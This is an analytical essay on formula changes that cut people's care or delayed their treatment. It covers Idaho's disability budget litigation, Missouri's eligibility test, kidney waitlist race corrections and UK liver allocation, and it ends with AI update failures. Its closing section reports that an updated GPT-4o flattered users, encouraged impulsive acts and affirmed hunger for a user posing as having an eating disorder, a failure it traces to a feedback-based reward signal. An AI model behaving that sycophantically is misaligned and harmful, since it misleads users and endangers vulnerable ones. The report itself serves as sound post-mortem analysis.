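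The draft letter also had no obvious place to report a change in the formula, even after four years of litigation over the 2011 update. The judge did not discuss this weakness. The department listed six situations in which assessors would use the "Other" box, such as conflicting information from two relatives, but a formula change was not among them. Winmill's suggested wording was better in this respect because it had a separate line for changes other than those in the assessment and required an explanation.

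### The records behind the formula

The department's staff started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or not credible, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked crucial answers from the assessments.

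Judge Winmill wrote that the department could not use 66 percent of its original sample. That figure fits a starting count of roughly 2,200 records, the number left after staff discarded the plainly wrong ones. The department lost about 79 percent of all 3,512 records, so the ruling understates the loss.

The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. That may well be right about sample size, but a smaller sample is only safe if the missing records resemble the ones that remain. Derrick Snow, the department's principal research analyst, found that they differed in at least one way, because Region 3, the area around Caldwell, had far fewer usable records than its size called for. He thought a change in the region's record-keeping was responsible. If people there had different needs or used different services, the weights would fit them less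 well than they fit people elsewhere.

Winmill concluded more broadly that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to a lack of quality control. This is an inference, since nobody had refitted the formula with clean data to see how much the weights changed. But only the department could have done that before it started using the formula, and it had not even asked why its software rejected a quarter of the final records.

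### What the department did not monitor

Staff knew they needed to recalculate the formula every year but hadn't done it. They had never checked how many people had budgets that were too low, or whether the formula was cutting budgets arbitrarily. Jean Christensen, a program manager, testified that the department looked at complaints but that this was not "a real good process" for judging outcomes.

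Christensen also testified that the department had always meant to test the formula regularly, but that it stopped all testing and improvement during the lawsuit on legal advice. The lawyers may have worried that bad results would become evidence. Because it stopped testing, the department did not find out how unreliable the formula was, though its unreliability was at issue in the lawsuit.

The court had only estimates of how many participants had inadequate budgets. Christensen said that about 15 percent of participants had a budget that "may need to be enhanced" because of their level of need. Snow estimated that up to 10 percent had inadequate budgets. In a program of 3,600 people, that is about 540 people by Christensen's estimate and up to 360 by Snow's.

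Reconsideration, a process in which a person reviewed the software's figure, also provided some evidence that the software set some budgets too low. Before the department abolished the process, reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with a good case were probably more likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't show that 62 percent of all budgets were too low.

The state mainly replied that the average participant used less than the authorized budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Most people could have money left over while hundreds went without the care they needed.

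One could criticize the department's statistic more strongly than the judge did, because it could not have revealed that budgets were too small. Participants weren't allowed to spend more than their budgets, so someone who needed $60,000 of care and had a budget of $40,000 would appear in the data as spending $40,000 at most. Average use could therefore never exceed the average budget, however many people needed more than they had.

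### Why appeals did not correct the errors

A formula that sets some budgets too low could still be fair overall if people had an easy way to get them corrected. In Idaho, a participant first asked for an informal review by one of two program managers, who could raise a budget only for "health and safety". The legislature had introduced this test in 2011 without defining it, and the department had no written definition either. Christensen, one of the managers, relied on her own judgment. If she turned someone down, the department told the person the result but not the reason. At the next stage, a hearing officer could send the case back to the department but could not change the budget.

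Many participants could not have appealed alone. As of March 2015, 859 participants had no legal guardian or conservator and did not live with a close relative. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, said that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and that an appeal took hours of gathering documents, followed by a hearing of two to four hours. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that someone without family or a willing volunteer could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." In 2009, the department had deleted a rule under which it paid coordinators to advocate for participants' unmet needs.

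Even a participant with good help could not use the most important evidence, the booklet containing their assessment scores. Part of the budget depended on the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, or SIB-R, in which an assessor scores tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food. The assessor wrote the scores in the booklet, which had about 20 pages, then copied them by hand to worksheets and added them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at questions and answers in the booklet, but they could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, because the publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people might prepare for the test.

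### The 2016 due process ruling

Winmill used *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the participants were owed. In that case the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability payments without first holding a full hearing, which gave recipients less protection than *Goldberg* had. Under *Mathews*, a court must weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

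Winmill first applied this test to the undefined "health and safety" standard. Participants could lose a great deal, and vague standards made mistakes likely. Writing a definition would cost something, but it would also save money by shortening hearings. The department therefore had to write one.

Winmill also took seriously the concerns of the private company that published the SIB-R booklet, but he thought the department could address most of them by releasing only the scoring pages, under a protective order. He weighed that limited harm against the large risk of arithmetic, copying and judgment errors that nobody could prove without the booklet, and concluded that keeping it out of hearings was unconstitutional.

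The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. The ruling doesn't apply the three factors to the formula itself. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Informal Notice of Rulemaking*, a draft for later rules, describes the decision the same way.

The evidence about errors explains why regular tests were ordered. If a formula will give hundreds of people too little, the state needs some way to find those people, and Idaho was relying on them to appeal. An appeal can correct one assessor's mistake, but participants can't tell from their own papers that a weight is wrong or that the data left out part of the state. Appeals in Arkansas had failed to reveal two software faults for much the same reason.

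The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so Winmill did not specify a repair. He ordered the department to work out a plan with the participants' lawyers to improve the formula and test it regularly, and warned that the court would impose a remedy if they could not agree. "The Court is not requiring perfection here," Winmill wrote. The department had 90 days to file this plan and three others, which covered the booklet, the health and safety standard, and a representative for each participant who appealed.

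Winmill rejected one important argument from the participants, that any cut made for budgetary reasons would put them at serious risk of institutionalization and so violate disability law. He refused to rule this way because it would have required Idaho to ignore its budget altogether. The state could still spend less on the program, as long as it used a reliable formula and a fair procedure.

### The settlement and the earlier budgets

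The dispute over secrecy ended in an agreement, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho approved after a hearing in June 2016 and issued as its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016). Participants may inspect and copy the data and methods behind their current and future budgets, and the public may see the methods too. The ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* tells participants that the department must show them how it came up with its formulas. This is a strong right for anyone who suspects a change and asks about it, but it is weaker than a changelog because people who don't know that a formula has changed have little reason to ask.

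The parties settled the rest of the case soon afterward, and Winmill approved the terms in January 2017. Holland & Hart's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, a law firm's summary, lists terms including a written health and safety standard, copies of the scoring booklet and clearer budget notices. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare also agreed to train and pay people to help with appeals. Most importantly, it promised to replace the 2011 formula.

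In the meantime, participants could keep an earlier budget if it was higher. The department says a person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached on or since July 1, 2011, and calls this the "injunction budget". This resembles a rollback, but the department restored people's old budgets while continuing to use the 2011 formula. The arrangement works well for people who were in the program before the change, but those who joined later have no earlier budget to return to and depend on the formula that the court found unreliable.

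### The secret manual

To replace the SIB-R, the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale–Adult Version (SIS-A) from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. A working group that included the participants' lawyers had first compared three assessment tools.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) describes how the new system would have worked. The assessor and the participant would discuss 49 items, such as interacting with people in the community. For each item they would try to agree on ratings from 0 to 4 for the type of support the person needs, how often, and for how much of the day. The ratings would put the person at a certain support level. The department would combine this level with the person's chosen living arrangement and look up a standard package of services in a table. The budget would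 then be

budget = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + … + rₙhₙ

where each h is the number of hours of a service in the package and each r is the rate the state pays for it. This is much easier to argue with than the 2011 formula. A participant can say that ten hours of a service are too few, but can hardly say what the weight on toileting should be.

The ratings were the hard part to check because assessors scored each item using the publisher's manual, which participants could not see. From late 2021 the participants' lawyers asked the department to make the manual available, on request, only to people who faced a cut and had signed a copyright form. The department was willing, but the publisher refused "under any circumstances". The refusal was odd because the publisher sold the manual on its website, where it listed qualifications for buyers but didn't require proof of them.

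The department asked the court to keep the manual from participants. It argued that its new notice would already include every rating, the scoring key and the method for turning ratings into a budget. This notice was far better than the one from 2011, and the argument had some force. But a participant who thought a 2 should have been a 3 would need to know how the assessor was supposed to choose between them.

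In August 2023, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale denied the request. Dale wrote that without the manual, the assessment "remains a black box for participants", who could not prove that an assessor had used it wrongly. Dale added that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". Dale encouraged the two sides to agree on limited disclosure, or to give participants access to independent assessors who had the manual. Dale doubted that the department's suggestion of a second assessment by someone new would do more than postpone the problem.

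The publisher had already given notice in April that it would not renew the contract that let Idaho use the SIS-A. The department asked the court to reconsider. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the court let the decision stand in March 2024. The participants had won the right to see how the system worked, but as a result Idaho lost the system and several years of preparation, and had to start looking for another tool.

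### The missed deadline and the contempt order

The settlement set a goal of finishing the new budget system within 24 months. After 36 months, Winmill set a deadline of June 2022, which the department also missed. The participants asked him to hold the department in contempt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), issued on March 31, goes through the department's defenses.

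The department first claimed that no court order required it to follow the settlement. The claim had some basis, because Judge Winmill had approved the settlement aloud in 2017 but forgotten to sign the written order. He signed it eight years late and added that the department itself had said the court could enforce the settlement.

Idaho had accepted extra Medicaid funds under the American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law, on the condition that it maintain its existing home care services. The department's next defense was that federal officials would therefore have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side until March 2024. It considered this too great a burden on participants and put off the new system.

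The participants' lawyers said that federal officials would have let the department go ahead if it gave new participants the higher of the two budgets. The company that carried out the assessments had also said it could find the staff. Winmill saw merit in the wish to avoid running two systems, but the department had not looked for money to pay for both and had never asked the court for more time. Although the order doesn't mention it, the delay also left the department without the comparison it needed to see who would lose. Running both systems would have produced an old and a new budget for the same people.

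Winmill largely sided with the department on the manual. He found that nobody in the working group had foreseen the problem and that choosing the SIS-A had been reasonable.

Finally, the department blamed the participants' lawyers for refusing to approve its plans for testing the formula and representing people in appeals. Winmill replied that the department could have submitted the plans to the court without their approval. Nine years after he ordered regular testing, the two sides still had not agreed on a plan for it.

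To avoid being held in contempt, the department had to show either that it could not possibly have complied or that it had taken every reasonable step. Winmill called the question of reasonable steps "a close call" and praised the department's efforts, but found it in contempt. The penalty was mild, requiring the department to pay the participants' lawyers for one year of monitoring the settlement.

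The lawyers had also asked for a different interim system, in which the approved cost of a person's services would set the budget and the old formula would apply only to those who chose it. Winmill refused because the change would need federal and legislative approval and would take time the department should spend on a permanent replacement. After thirteen years with the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole state agencies.

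### The position in 2026

In November 2024 the court appointed Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights organization in Georgia, as special master. As an outside expert, she helps the two sides carry out the settlement and reports to the judge. In September 2025 the state held online sessions about choosing another assessment tool, and in January 2026 it still had no new formula. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) gives the state's explanation that it "has had to go back to square one".

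According to the overview, the court ordered Idaho to find a completely different model. According to the contempt order, however, the court ruled that participants might need the manual, and the publisher then refused to work with the state. The overview also attributes the 2022 delay to new concerns from the participants' lawyers and omits the department's own decision to wait.

Funding depended on the state's version. In 2022 the legislature raised the rates for residential habilitation, which helps disabled people with daily life in their own homes. Part of the increase was for new services under the settlement. Because the new budget system never arrived, the overview suggested taking that part back. The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that legislators did so in House Bill 863, which cuts payments to these providers by $21.8 million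 in the fiscal year that began in July 2026. Together with an earlier cut, the bill lowers providers' rates by 10 percent, though its supporters say the rates remain 33 percent higher than four years before.

Jodi New, who owns a company that provides this care, had used the 2022 increase to raise her staff's pay from $12 to $18 an hour. She told the newspaper that she would have to let her program director go and any further cuts would probably force her to close. The bill lowers what the state pays providers but does not change the formula, so participants could keep their injunction budgets and still have trouble finding anyone to provide the care.

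## Formula changes announced in advance in Missouri, American kidney transplants and British liver transplants

In Arkansas and Idaho, people learned of a new formula only after it had cut their care. If secrecy caused most of that harm, publishing and explaining a formula early should prevent much of it. Missouri published the first draft of a new eligibility test for home care almost six years before the test fully replaced the old one. The organizations that manage transplant waiting lists in the US and the UK also announced major changes and wrote to patients about them. Missouri's openness spared many people from losing care, but the transplant cases show that a formula can disadvantage a group of patients for years even when no one hides it.

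### Missouri's first draft

Missouri decides who qualifies for Medicaid home care by giving people points for the help they need. It had used the same basic criteria since 1982. In 2017 the legislature raised the threshold from 21 points to 24 to save money. It also lowered the limit on state spending for each person's personal care from 100 percent of the cost of a nursing home to 60 percent. Osman and colleagues report that people with the greatest needs went from six hours of care a day to four.

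The higher threshold did not have the effect the state projected, partly because people's scores rose too. According to a state audit covered by the Kansas City radio station KCUR, 74 percent of the 5,500 people reassessed between July 2017 and May 2018 got higher scores, which let them stay in the program. Assessors may have scored more generously once a few points decided whether someone kept their care, or people may have described their needs more fully. Running old questionnaires through a new formula can't predict this, because the answers may change.

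Officials at Missouri's Department of Health and Senior Services also thought the higher threshold was excluding people who should have qualified. They hired consultants to design a new scoring system and put the first draft online in December 2018. The department's *Blended LOC System Within the InterRAI HC* (2018) sets out the formula as a series of if/then rules that refer to questions by code. One rule gives 9 points if the answer to item N7b is 2 or 3 and certain other answers are 3 or higher.

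Missouri was unusually open about its formula. Osman, Paul and Weil asked all 50 states for records and obtained the formulas of only five (*Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, 2025). But participants and their advocates could not tell from Missouri's if/then rules who would lose care. To find out, they needed real questionnaires to run through the formula.

Upturn, the nonprofit where the three researchers work, did this with Legal Services of Eastern Missouri, using a sample of assessment data. They found that the draft would disqualify as many as 66 percent of the people then eligible. The result surprised the state, which had not intended to remove nearly that many. Unlike the cerebral palsy fault in Arkansas, the problem was in the published rules, so a vendor that implemented them without error would have reproduced it.

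### How the rule changed before adoption

In March 2019 Jessica Bax, who ran the division in charge of home care, wrote to care providers that "significant changes are needed in some areas of the algorithm". In *Level of Care (LOC) Transformation Project* (2019), she asked them for details of people whose needs the draft did not capture, and promised a second draft. *Level of Care Transformation*, a slide presentation by Schaefer and Engler, two of the division's officials, lists the main complaints: scores were consistently lower under the draft, mental health diagnoses needed more weight, and the scoring of everyday activities needed review.

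The second draft had twelve categories. It scored toileting, dressing and bathing separately, whereas the 1982 criteria had grouped them as "personal care". It also gave cognition its own category and added one for safety, which covered falls, balance and eyesight. Some treatments, such as oxygen, no longer earned points.

The consulting firm Mercer then tested version 2.2 and found that 19 percent of eligible people would lose their place. The department revised the formula again and estimated that the final version, 2.3, would remove 8 to 9 percent. Osman and colleagues note that the state did not audit this version.

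They also argue that with an objective measure of need, a similar share of people would have been eligible under every version, and that the state seems to have adjusted the formula until the number of denials was acceptable. The figures support this reading, but formulas are tested so that they can be adjusted after a bad result. A better objection is that if a formula removes 9 percent of participants, the percentage doesn't show whether they are the people who need the least help or people whose needs the formula measures badly.

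Under the final rule, a person generally needs 18 points to qualify. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Title XIX Recipients and Applicants* gives 3 points each for needing limited help with moving about, eating, toileting, bathing, dressing and preparing meals. Someone who needs limited help with all six qualifies with exactly 18 points. Someone who needs limited help with the other five but can eat without help and has no special diet gets 15 and doesn't qualify unless another category adds points. People who are bedbound or depend totally on others to eat qualify automatically.

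The official announcement was easy to misunderstand because a lower threshold sounds more generous. In February 2021 the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Title XIX Recipients and Applicants* described the proposal as one that "lowers the assessed need points requirement" from 24 to 18. But the points no longer measured the same things, and thousands of people who had 24 under the old scoring would not reach 18 under the new. Missouri included the formula in its notice, which Arkansas had not done, but a participant still had to calculate both scores to see what the change meant.

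### Three years with both tests

The new criteria took effect at the end of October 2021, but Missouri also kept the old ones and accepted anyone who qualified under either. It did so to comply with the conditions on its American Rescue Plan money (Highland, 2024, *Level of Care Transformation Update*). Idaho had faced a similar requirement to run two systems and had postponed its new one instead.

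Because of this arrangement, for nearly three years nobody lost eligibility merely because the scoring had changed. Since each person had two scores, Missouri also had a regression test on real cases. Advocates could see which of their clients would not qualify under the new scoring, and they raised these cases with the state.

The old criteria ended on October 1, 2024. KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) reports the department's figure that 7,818 of the about 68,000 people in the program each month were at risk of losing their services. That is about 11.5 percent, somewhat more than the earlier estimate, although the two figures may not cover quite the same people. Another 7,708 people had gained eligibility under the new criteria since November 2021. These gains and possible losses don't cancel out, because the gains occurred over three years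 and the losses could occur over the next year. The department did not estimate the net change.

A department spokesperson said that the new test would direct care to people with greater needs. Jennifer Gundy, whose center in southwest Missouri supported 370 people at home, expected 18 percent of them, about 67, to lose their services. She said that most of the 67 still needed help, including people with severe diabetes, trouble moving around or complicated medication. Legal Services of Eastern Missouri identified a 70-year-old client who had had a stroke and weighed less than 100 pounds. She could not bathe or make meals alone and had no family in the area. She received 40 hours of help a week but would not qualify at her next review.

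These examples come from opponents of the change and don't show how common such cases were, but they were known before the old test ended. Gundy said advocates had been raising concerns for about two years. In her view, the advocates could now only wait until enough people had gone into hospitals or nursing homes to support a class action.

The state did less to notify participants directly of the switch than to publish the formula. In July 2024 Melanie Highland, then the division's director, promised staff and "stakeholders" 30 days' notice and encouraged care providers to prepare participants who might lose their place, so whether participants were warned depended partly on their providers. After the switch, each participant stayed in the program until their regular reassessment.

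The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services also wrote an explanation for people who failed the new test. In it, the department said that the criteria had recently changed to focus on hands-on help instead of diagnoses and doctors' orders, and that, according to the reassessment, they "no longer need the level of care" that nursing home residents get. This was misleading for people whose health was the same as the year before, because only the state's definition had changed. In a training session, the state advised people delivering the news to "put a positive spin on ineligibility".

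As in Arkansas and Idaho, an appeal could not change the formula itself. *A Toolkit for Providers and Participants to Understand Missouri's New Eligibility Process* (2024), by Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, warns that people had to appeal within 10 days to keep their services during the appeal, and might have to repay the cost of those services if they lost.

Publishing the formula let outsiders compare it with the official rule. The rule awards points for therapy according to how often a doctor has ordered it, but Osman and colleagues found that the home care formula counts the sessions a person received in the past seven days. Someone with an order for weekly therapy who missed that week's session may get 0 points instead of 3. The form for nursing home applicants follows the rule, so the same person could score higher when applying to a nursing home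 than when trying to stay at home.

### A software change in the same program

Missouri was much less open about a later change to the software that stores people's care plans. Its letter about the change, the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Home and Community Based Services Notice*, is undated but probably went out in 2025 or later. The letter carries the name of Governor Mike Kehoe, who took office in January 2025, and Jameson (2025), in *Home and Community Based Services (HCBS) Policy Updates*, referred that May to a new case management system called Fusion.

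The department told participants that the new system added up the time for their services differently, which had changed the total time an aide spent in each person's home. The form letter did not give the old or new total, or indicate whether the time had gone up or down. The department said it would not send the formal notice that accompanies a cut, and that people could not appeal, because the time for each task had stayed the same.

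This resembles Idaho's argument, which the Ninth Circuit rejected, that calculating a smaller budget did not reduce anyone's services. A person whose total fell would have an aide at home for less time each month. The letter made this change less silent than Idaho's in 2011, since people learned that the software was responsible. But a participant could not work out from the letter what had changed in the addition, or check whether the new total was right.

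### How a race term delayed kidney transplants

In the American kidney case, the harmful formula was already in use and anyone could look it up. Doctors usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter the blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, rather than measure it directly. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, means worse kidney function. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 milliliters per minute, and people with more waiting time generally get higher priority.

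For years, some of the equations included a race term that raised the estimate for Black patients. One widely used version from 2009 multiplied the result by about 1.16. If a Black patient's estimate without the term was 18, the equation gave about 21, and the patient could not start accruing waiting time, although someone of another race with the same blood test, age and sex could. A Black patient's estimate without the term had to fall to about 17, three points lower than for other patients, before waiting time began. Kidney disease can progress slowly, so that further decline could take years.

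A Black patient who checked the laboratory's arithmetic would have found it correct. Detecting the harm required recalculating the result without the race term and comparing the dates on which the patient would have qualified with and without it.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, voted in June 2022 to prohibit race-based calculations. The ban took effect on July 27 and corrected the formula for new candidates, but people already on the list kept their late start dates. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes a second policy, which restores their lost waiting time. The board approved it unanimously in December 2022, and it took effect on January 5, 2023.

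### Giving back the waiting time

The second policy required every kidney transplant program to find the candidates on its list who were registered as Black or African American and check their old test results. The OPTN rule covers candidates with documents showing an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. Programs had to apply for the earlier start date for these candidates and confirm by January 3, 2024, that they had finished.

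They also had to write to every kidney candidate twice, whatever the person's race. According to the *Implementation notice* from the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the first letter described the review and the second told each person whether they were eligible. Patients therefore learned of the review without first having to suspect a problem, unlike Idaho participants, who have to ask for the methods behind their budgets. The letters also gave patients a reason to speak up if the hospital had registered them under the wrong race or their records were incomplete.

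By July 5, 2023, the hospitals had completed 6,103 corrections, and another 338 were incomplete, according to an OPTN monitoring report. The median correction was 1.7 years. By then, 506 of the candidates with corrected dates had received a kidney. Only 12 of the 232 active programs had confirmed that they had finished.

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* gives later figures from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, which added a total of 51,061 years to their credited waiting time. The median correction was still 1.7 years, but the mean was 2.4 years because some people got back far more. Good Morning America reported on a patient named Evans, whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

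The study covered 181,314 candidates and linked the policy to an increase in transplants for Black patients. ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings, but also that rates have since begun to decline again. One would expect a one-time correction to produce a temporary rise, because the policy has little further effect once the people who moved up the list have received kidneys. It also does nothing for patients who have trouble getting onto the list.

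The correction also came too late for patients who had died waiting. It depended on old laboratory results, and although patients could sometimes supply a missing result, without one they could not prove the earlier date. Still, the network tried to make up for past harm, which Idaho's injunction did not do.

### How the British liver score ranks patients

Before 2018, the UK's transplant units mostly chose among their own patients when a liver became available. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation, run before the new scheme began, that compared this system with allocation by need, by expected success and by "transplant benefit", which combines the two. In the simulation, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

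NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ allocation, introduced the new system on March 20, 2018, for livers from donors who had died of brain death. Its staff gave presentations on what would change, and in *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, the patient charity PSC Support told people on the list to expect a letter. Patients could learn that the score took account of their age, time on the list and blood tests, but a young patient could not have worked out from this whether the new system would help or hurt them.

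The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. It predicts how long the patient would live with this liver and how long without a transplant, then subtracts:

benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

The first quantity represents utility, or how much good the liver would do. The second represents need, and a smaller number means a more urgent case. The patient with the largest difference ranks first.

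The score counts only the next five years of survival, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 40 years with a transplant and three without, while a 65-year-old would live 12 years with one and one year without. Over their whole lives, the younger patient would gain 37 years and the older patient 11. But within the five years that count, the younger patient gains two years and the older patient gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

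Most people survive at least five years after a liver transplant, so the first quantity doesn't vary much between patients. The ranking therefore depends mainly on who would die soonest without a transplant, and ignores the decades that a young patient might gain. A short horizon is defensible because survival predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. But leaving out the later years amounts to predicting that they will be the same for everyone.

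### What happened to younger patients

In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. Allen, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the scheme met its objectives in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). But two years is too short to tell whether the scheme produced more years of life overall, since most of a young recipient's extra years would come much later.

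More livers also went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. In August 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. This average doesn't account for how ill people were, and some younger patients may have been able to wait more safely. Death rates on the waiting list had also become more equal across ages, which counts in the scheme's favor.

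NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. That is a good answer if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* also lists increasing the years of life gained from donated livers as an aim, and a five-year limit disadvantages the patients who could gain the most.

Liver cancer poses a different problem for the score. A patient's liver can work fairly well while a tumor grows, so blood tests may make the case look less urgent than it is. If the score overestimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, it subtracts too much and ranks the patient too low. The overall death rate could still fall, so only separate results for cancer patients would reveal the error.

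Allen and colleagues write that NHS Blood and Transplant keeps monitoring the scheme and investigates signs that it may disadvantage some patients. In a 2021 paper for its liver advisory group, the organization reported that an attempt to update the score's estimates had produced "unexpected results". The group traced part of the problem to the year of registration that the model used as its baseline. It agreed to use the latest group of patients, from 2013 to 2016, as the baseline instead of the earliest year in the data. The paper examined the effect of that change, which is the kind of check that Idaho's staff had meant to make every year but didn't.

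The reviews have continued, including NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The organization has also been considering whether to change the scheme, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, has asked transplant recipients, people on the waiting list and their families for their views.

### Testing totals and testing groups

The tests before these changes mostly measured totals. Those were enough to stop Missouri's first draft, because a loss of up to 66 percent was obviously unacceptable, and to predict that the liver scheme would reduce deaths on the waiting list. But the total in the liver simulation could improve while younger patients waited longer, and the delay for Black kidney patients could be measured only when someone recalculated their results separately.

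Letters to patients could not fill this gap, because a young person on the liver list knew that a new score was in use but could not see how long others of the same age were waiting. The kidney letters were more useful because the network had already identified the affected group and the hospitals could offer a remedy.

Missouri could have checked how the change would affect different groups before it ended the old test. It had two scores for thousands of people, and it could have used the formula's twelve categories to see where those about to lose care had lost points. The department could then have checked whether people with strokes or severe diabetes were overrepresented among the 7,818, but the spokesperson gave only the total.

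## Updates that made ChatGPT and Claude worse in 2025 and 2026

Like Missouri and the British liver scheme, AI companies test their updates before release, but bad ones still get through. The most detailed accounts of these failures are the companies' own post-mortems, written after the fix. Outsiders can rarely check these reports, and a company has reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. But the reports give dates and causes, and some of the admissions are embarrassing enough to be credible.

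### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On April 24 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

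OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. For each one, the company trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe. If the score is a weighted sum, as Idaho's budget was, adding a new signal reduces the old signals' influence on what the model learns, even though their weights don't change, because the model has another way to score well.

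The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. At the same time, OpenAI was changing how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked good when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

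Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as math and coding, and the results were generally good. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

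OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease. It went with the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to earn good ratings. Flattery would raise a model's score on such a test, so the test was poorly suited to detecting it, just as Idaho's figures on average spending could not have shown that budgets were too small. Users who have just been praised for a bad idea are also poorly placed to report the problem.

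OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The bad version was in use for three days before the first repair and for about five days in total. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old version.

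OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it made no announcement. It later admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, had called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer follow-up in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025).

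In the longer post, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behavior problems even when the A/B test results look good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

The GPT-4o failure began in training, so the model itself had changed. In August 2025 some people began getting worse answers from Anthropic's model, Claude, although nobody had retrained it. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three separate bugs in the systems that deliver the model to users.

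The earliest was a routing bug that, from August 5, sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for extremely long texts. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong place, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. The share was much lower on other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

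The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation reached the wrong kind of server, its follow-up messages usually went there too. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, a difference that the overall share of misrouted requests doesn't show. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

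Another bug corrupted the text. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. On August 25 Anthropic put a faulty setting on its servers with Google chips, and an optimization meant to make them faster sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong. An answer to a question in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters. This lasted about three days for the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and eight days for Sonnet 4.

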